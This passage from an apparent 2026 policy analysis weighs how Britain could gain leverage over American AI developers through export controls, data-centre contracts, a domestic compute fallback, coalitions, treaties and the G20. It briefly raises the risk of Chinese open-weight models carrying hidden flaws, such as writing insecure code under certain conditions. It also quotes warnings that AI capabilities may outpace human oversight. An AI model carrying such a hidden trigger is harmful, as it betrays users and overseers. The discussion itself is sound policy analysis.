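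Ministers could also use export controls to ban staff in London from sending certain code or weights abroad. This would have little effect on technology already on Google's American computers, and Washington could respond with restrictions of its own. If it gave Google an order like the one Anthropic received in June, researchers in London could lose access to a model they had helped create.

Parliament could even take control of the British company. In April 2025 it passed a similar law in a single day, letting ministers direct the Chinese owners of British Steel to keep their furnaces at Scunthorpe running. Taking over the AI company would achieve less because, unlike the furnaces, Google's weights and most of its computers are already abroad. Researchers could also resign, and the government could not replace the machines they used.

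Taking control of a foreign-owned company can backfire. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Carmakers around the world began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months. Control of Google DeepMind's headquarters would be even less useful to Britain if Google moved the work to America.

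Britain can regulate Google DeepMind more effectively than it can regulate DeepMind's rivals, but it cannot veto the company's models. Google decides where to train them and when to release them. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

### Why the Dutch have not used ASML against Washington

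The Netherlands has a stronger asset in ASML than Britain has in Google DeepMind. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House calls the company a "geopolitical bargaining chip", but the Dutch government has so far mostly used its power over ASML's exports to support American policy on China.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The American government wanted to stop the sale but lacked the legal power, because American parts reportedly made up less than 25% of the machine's value. It pressed the Dutch government instead. Reuters later reported that American officials had given Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. Soon afterwards his government decided not to renew the licence,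 and ASML never delivered the machine.

The controls then spread to less advanced machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The Dutch began requiring licences for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in September 2023. The next month the United States claimed authority over sales of two older DUV models to certain Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts.

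The Dutch won some concessions. In September 2024 they brought the two older models under their own licensing system, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States widened its rules on foreign-made equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands, which already had similar controls. ASML's importance gave Dutch officials a say in how the restrictions worked, but they had to accept much of the policy behind them. The restrictions also threatened sales to China, which made up more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024.

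A Dutch threat to withhold machines from American chip factories would be effective but not very credible. *L* in the earlier test for leverage would be enormous, because American factories could not expand production of the most advanced chips without ASML. But existing machines would keep working for a while, and Washington could quickly retaliate by stopping exports from ASML's San Diego factory, which makes the light sources for its machines. The Netherlands also relies on American military protection. ASML's monopoly even made the Dutch a target of American pressure, since Washington would have had little reason to press them if China could have bought the machines elsewhere.

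Arm, the chip designer in Cambridge, would give Britain less leverage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all use its technology in data-centre processors, and British export law can already stop Arm from licensing some advanced designs to China. But a ban on new licences for American companies would not disable existing chips, and it would take years to have its full effect. In that time, the companies could switch to Intel, AMD or RISC-V, a free alternative to Arm's technology. Arm's majority owner, SoftBank, is also one of OpenAI's largest investors and would have good reason to resist a ban.

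## Which bargains would give Britain a stronger hand?

Britain would gain most from bargains that still give it something useful when an American promise fails. A contract with an AI company cannot override an order from Washington, but it can let Britain use the company's chips during a cut-off. Such a contract can also make it harder for the company to agree to an informal request like the one in September.

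### Hosting data centres in return for access

In a "compute for access" bargain, a country hosts data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. Coleman and Lawrence want Burnham's new AI taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs, to negotiate such deals and secure long-term access by the end of this Parliament. The idea fits Anton Leicht's argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries like Britain should use their leverage for their own national interests and give up trying to steer AI development in America.

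American developers are short of sites, electricity and public tolerance for new data centres. Britain could offer all three, but it is not an obvious place to build. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. A fast grid connection is therefore probably Britain's best offer, although it would mean a longer wait for factories and housing developments that also need power.

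The contract would help with safety as well as supply only if it named AISI and specified how many weeks before release the institute would get each model. A promise of access for "British customers" would cover only models already on sale.

Britain would also do better to release power to a company in stages, for example 250 megawatts a year for four years, as long as the company keeps its promises. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign investor bargains from strength until it has built its mine or factory, after which the host can demand better terms. Microsoft could abandon Loughton cheaply because Nscale had not yet installed the chips. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a company would keep needing British consent to expand or rebuild.

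### What could the contract do after an American order?

Suppose an American company has built a 1-gigawatt data-centre campus in Yorkshire. Under its contract, the company must supply its newest models to hospitals and the Ministry of Defence, give AISI each model four weeks before release, and reserve 5% of the campus's computing capacity for British use in an emergency. The company then receives an export-control order like the one in June, forbidding it to serve foreign nationals.

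If American export law banned a company from serving Britain, the company would stop. Wilfully breaking that law can mean up to 20 years in prison, and no compensation clause would persuade executives to risk that. A British court might award damages, since under English law a ban by a company's home country does not automatically excuse it from work it agreed to do in Britain. But companies usually insist on a clause that excuses them when they obey a government.

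The reserved chips would be more useful than damages. If each chip and its cooling draw about 2 kilowatts, 5% of the campus would run about 25,000 chips, slightly more than Microsoft's site at Loughton would have had. Britain could use them to run an open-weight model for essential services. A US order about one company's model would not automatically cover the chips, although Washington could issue another that did. The contract would have to let a British operator take over the machines, because an American operator might refuse.

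Britain has defied an American export control before. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Margaret Thatcher's government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies from obeying him. One of them, John Brown, shipped turbines that contained General Electric parts, and Washington punished it by restricting its American supplies. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The Act is still in force, but a minister could not use it to retrieve a model from a computer in Virginia. It worked for John Brown because the finished turbines were already in Scotland.

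The contract would be much stronger against a request, because a request does not make it illegal to keep a promise.

| What the company promised | After a legal order | After an informal request |
|---|---|---|
| Models for British public services | It stops supplying them | It must supply them or break the contract |
| Early access for AISI | It stops giving access | It must give access or break the contract |
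| Emergency use of chips in Britain | Britain can probably still use them | Britain can still use them |
| Compensation | Britain gets none if the contract excuses obedience to governments | Britain can claim it |
| Help in applying for an American licence | The company must apply | No licence is needed |

If the contract conflicted with a White House request, the company could ask officials to put the request into a formal order. The officials might do so, but a formal order would be easier to challenge than an informal request, as events in June showed.

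Coleman and Lawrence expect companies with money invested in Britain to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. There is reason to doubt how much that would achieve, given what happened in June. Anthropic had lost every customer for its two newest models, a far stronger reason to lobby than a British campus would have been, and it still took 18 days to get the controls lifted. A British contract might have helped more on 26 June, when the Commerce Department chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 again, because it would have given Anthropic a financial reason to ask for British hospitals and AISI to be included.

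### A fallback that Britain runs itself

Coleman and Lawrence also propose a target for computing capacity under British legal and operational control, large enough to keep critical public services, scientific work and national security systems running if foreign models became unavailable. The taskforce would decide which services qualify and publish the target within six months. Those services would need to be able to switch between models, and open-weight models would run on the British-controlled machines.

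This doesn't depend on a foreign company or government keeping a promise, but Britain has to pay for it. At Isambard-AI's price of roughly £41,000 a chip, 25,000 chips would cost about £1 billion before electricity and staff. Even Isambard-AI alone could answer many short requests in an emergency. If each group of eight chips produced 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, the whole machine would produce about 12 billion an hour, enough for 12 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or more than 20 an hour for every civil servant. But an AI agent may use a million tokens on one long task, and the machine could complete only about 12,000 of those an hour.

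The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so by adopting them Britain might replace its dependence on America with a different security risk. Running the weights on isolated British machines would stop a model from sending data to China and its developer from switching it off, but the model could still have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances. AISI could look for such flaws but could not prove there were none, much as the engineers at Banbury could not vouch for everything in Huawei's equipment. Britain could reduce the risk by keeping several models from different countries ready to use.

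Open-weight models also trail the best private ones by some months, judging by the AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tests. A hospital summarising patient records could tolerate that delay, but a security team facing attackers with the newest model might not. The fallback would not give AISI access to unreleased models either. In a negotiation, it would mainly help by letting British ministers refuse an American demand without fearing that essential services would fail immediately.

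### Pooling the supply chain

Britain has no monopoly like ASML's, but South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for printing advanced chips. Coleman and Lawrence see Britain as well placed to bring together these countries and the Netherlands, because it has technical talent they lack and close ties to both the United States and Europe. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also advises the government to build alliances that would give Britain leverage. In such an alliance, Britain would contribute AISI's testing and get the protection of partners whose exports the United States needs.

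The most aggressive version of the coalition would threaten to disrupt American AI unless Washington accepted limits on it. Leicht discusses such a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. He thinks it is honest about what forcing a change in American policy would take, but that no government would adopt it. The members would have no easy way to back down, and Washington could richly reward the first one to leave. If four countries each had an independent 80% chance of holding firm, the chance that all four would do so is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

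The United States is organising the same suppliers itself. It and nine other participants in its Pax Silica initiative recently signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and opposes the pact. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed the initiative's first declaration in December 2025, and would find it awkward to join a rival group that threatened the United States.

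A coalition of customers would be easier to hold together. In the earlier example, an AI company earned 4% of its revenue in Britain, and a British testing rule delayed every launch worldwide by a month. Complying was worthwhile only if the company saw at least an 86% chance of a ban. Suppose the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada adopted the same rule and accepted the same test, and together with Britain accounted for 32% of the company's revenue. Complying would still cost £687 million a year, but losing all these markets would cost £6.4 billion, so an 11% chance of a ban would be enough to make complying worthwhile.

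Washington could still threaten the company's American earnings, and members would have to agree on who runs the test. But a member would gain little by leaving a common testing rule, because the company would still have to take the test for the other members, and the departing member would lose its influence over it. Britain could start by sharing AISI's results and methods with these countries, which does not require anyone to threaten Washington.

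### A treaty on access and testing

The nuclear agreements suggest a more formal bargain with Washington, although neither government appears to have proposed one for frontier AI. Their closest step so far is the defence AI deal that Koopman reported in September. A treaty on access could contain three promises:

- AISI receives new models at the same time as American agencies
- Washington gives a fixed period of notice before cutting off British users
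- named British bodies get the same treatment as American ones under any export control

The first promise would matter most to AISI, which may not have time to finish its tests before a launch if it has to test second. Britain could offer its test results, relevant intelligence and matching controls on exports to China. Washington might also ask Britain not to regulate American developers, which would be a lot to give up for access that AISI already has most of the time.

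The secret Quebec Agreement did not bind Congress, whereas the 1958 agreement was backed by a change in American law and has lasted. Congress also changed the law on arms exports in 2023, and in 2024 the State Department exempted Britain and Australia from licences for many defence goods. A similar exemption for AISI would be harder for a single official to cancel.

Even a ratified treaty would not bind Washington completely. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. Washington would also insist on an exception for national security, as both sides did in 1958, and it would probably have invoked that exception in June. The treaty would be more useful in a case like September's, where the Americans mainly wanted to go first, because American officials would have had to invoke the exception openly against an ally to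 gain a few weeks.

### Making Britain the expert on verification

Coleman and Lawrence call Britain's safety expertise its "main strategic leverage". They suggest that Britain specialise in technology for checking whether the United States and China are complying with a future agreement to slow AI development. Neither country would accept limits on training if it thought the other was cheating. Britain would pay for the research, buy equipment from firms such as Amodo in Sheffield, and let those firms test their equipment in real facilities. In return, Britain would get a place in negotiations that might otherwise exclude it. Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, now runs the taskforce, which should make cooperation with AISI easier.

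Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has and what the chips are doing, without seeing secret model weights or customers' data. They could check a random sample of machines rather than every one. If a country used 1% of its declared servers for forbidden training, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Undeclared data centres would be harder to find, and inspectors would have to look for them by tracking chip sales and electricity use and studying satellite images.

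Britain has worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists studied how inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling a warhead without learning its design. They developed a detector that showed only a red or green light, and rehearsed an inspection in Norway with radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon. The work was technically valuable, but no disarmament treaty has yet used it. Britain could likewise solve AI verification and find that neither great power wants the solution.

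China might also reject inspectors from one of America's closest allies. Britain could address this by publishing its designs so that both sides could build and check the equipment themselves, but anyone could then use the designs without Britain's help, as with AISI's Inspect software. The stronger case for the investment is that it gives Britain influence over how an agreement works before anyone signs it, and costs far less than a frontier model. Coleman and Lawrence also recommend expanding AISI's biology laboratory, since Washington and Beijing both fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

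### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's own plan relies on convening power, the ability to set an agenda and bring governments together to discuss it. AI was not a priority for him before he took office, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. By September he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency, which ends with a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

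AISI gave Burnham evidence that the plan was urgent. Its directors wrote to him on 29 November, the day before he appeared at the Liaison Committee (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the transcript in Byrne, Burnham quotes their warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors said they were highly uncertain about this. They also told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

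Burnham published the letter that afternoon and announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. AISI has no power over developers, but its advice had helped persuade a prime minister to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI was also due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

The Compact would rest on the four principles that Burnham gave the Liaison Committee. The government also calls them guardrails. Each leaves a difficult question open.

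| Guardrail | What the G20 would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Human control | Who must be able to stop a model, and how quickly |
| Openness about risks and incidents | What counts as an incident, and which governments hear of it |
| Independent checks on developers | Who chooses the experts, and whether American companies would admit Chinese ones |
| AI for good, kept from bad actors | Whether developers may still publish a model's weights |

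A strict ban on publishing model weights would keep powerful models from some criminals, but it would also stop Britain from getting new models for the fallback that Coleman and Lawrence propose.

The Budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which may do more for the Compact than the money, because a government without its own testers has little reason to support independent checks that it cannot carry out.

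The United States had set out its position before Burnham announced the Compact. At the start of September, a White House official said it would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Days later, every G20 member, including Britain, backed American-led principles that favoured using existing regulators and basing rules on demonstrated harm (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). The loss of control that AISI's directors fear has not yet happened, so it would be hard to regulate under those principles.

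President Trump said that month that AI should be left "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). On 29 September he announced an accord under which leading companies would police themselves, with internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). This may give Burnham an opening, because he could ask for AISI to carry out some of the external reviews. Burnham has also adopted Trump's word "guardrails", telling MPs that it helped to have everyone "talking the same language".

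Some of the companies seem more willing. Burnham said developers had told him that governments needed to intervene. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December, although nothing suggests they were answering Burnham. At the G20's technology meeting in September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked officials to set up safety tests, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed restrictions on open-weight models (*US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

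Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when Britain last chaired the G20, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico. Brown's London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal power over banks but agrees standards that national regulators then apply. A similar board for AI could set common tests. But in 2009 the United States was in a financial crisis and wanted other countries to act with it. It now opposes new bodies and could block one, because the G20 works by consensus.

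Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government also intends to seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home. Waiting makes it easier for other countries to doubt how strongly Britain believes in the guardrails. A British duty to report incidents would give Burnham a working example to show other leaders. If the full G20 refused, a smaller group could still adopt common tests, as the customers' coalition would.

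### Should Britain try to influence AI safety at all?

Leicht would regard much of this effort as misdirected. He argues that a safety rule for a large foreign market in practice governs how American companies develop AI, because they cannot sensibly build a separate product for that market. European data protection law succeeded in this way because officials settled much of it before many politicians were paying attention, but AI is now too prominent for that. A developer can ask the US administration to fight a burdensome foreign rule, and Leicht expects even a Democratic president to resist European regulation of American AI.

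Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it uses up leverage that a middle power needs for its own economy and security, and lets American opponents of AI safety portray it as a European import. He would rather see middle powers strengthen their defences against AI-enabled crime and prepare for economic upheaval. If AI moves income from workers to American companies, the American government can tax the companies and help its workers, but Britain may be unable to do either. He thinks only a country that has first made itself stronger might one day influence AI development.

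The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports much of Leicht's argument. Britain retreated over Americans' data in the Apple case, and a request from the White House was enough to keep new models from AISI. But the argument is weaker against testing than against regulation. Developers repaired safeguards after AISI's tests because they wanted the help, without any British law or threat. The NCSC also learned from these tests what attackers would soon be able to do, which is the kind of defence Leicht recommends. Britain therefore has a selfish reason to ask for early access for AISI in any bargain over compute.

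Coleman and Lawrence share his aim of securing access but think Britain's safety expertise can help it bargain for that access. Threatening to withdraw the expertise would be a weak move, since Britain would lose its own early warnings if AISI stopped testing. The expertise works better as a reason for others to keep Britain involved, especially when the alternatives look less trustworthy. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Companies and foreign governments that share those doubts have more reason to want a British opinion.

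Others think Britain should stay close to Washington. When an adviser told the Financial Times that Burnham's team wanted a less "US-centric" AI strategy, UnHerd (2026) asked whom Britain was supposed to turn to, since the United States and China dominate the field. No other ally can supply frontier models on the same scale, and Britain could lose intelligence and defence cooperation as well as AI in a public quarrel. But staying close did not secure AISI's access to new models in September. On the 22nd, the day City AM reported the new defence AI deal, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models that AISI had reportedly not been allowed to test. Goodwill may have helped Narayan regain access in October, but those models were already out by then.
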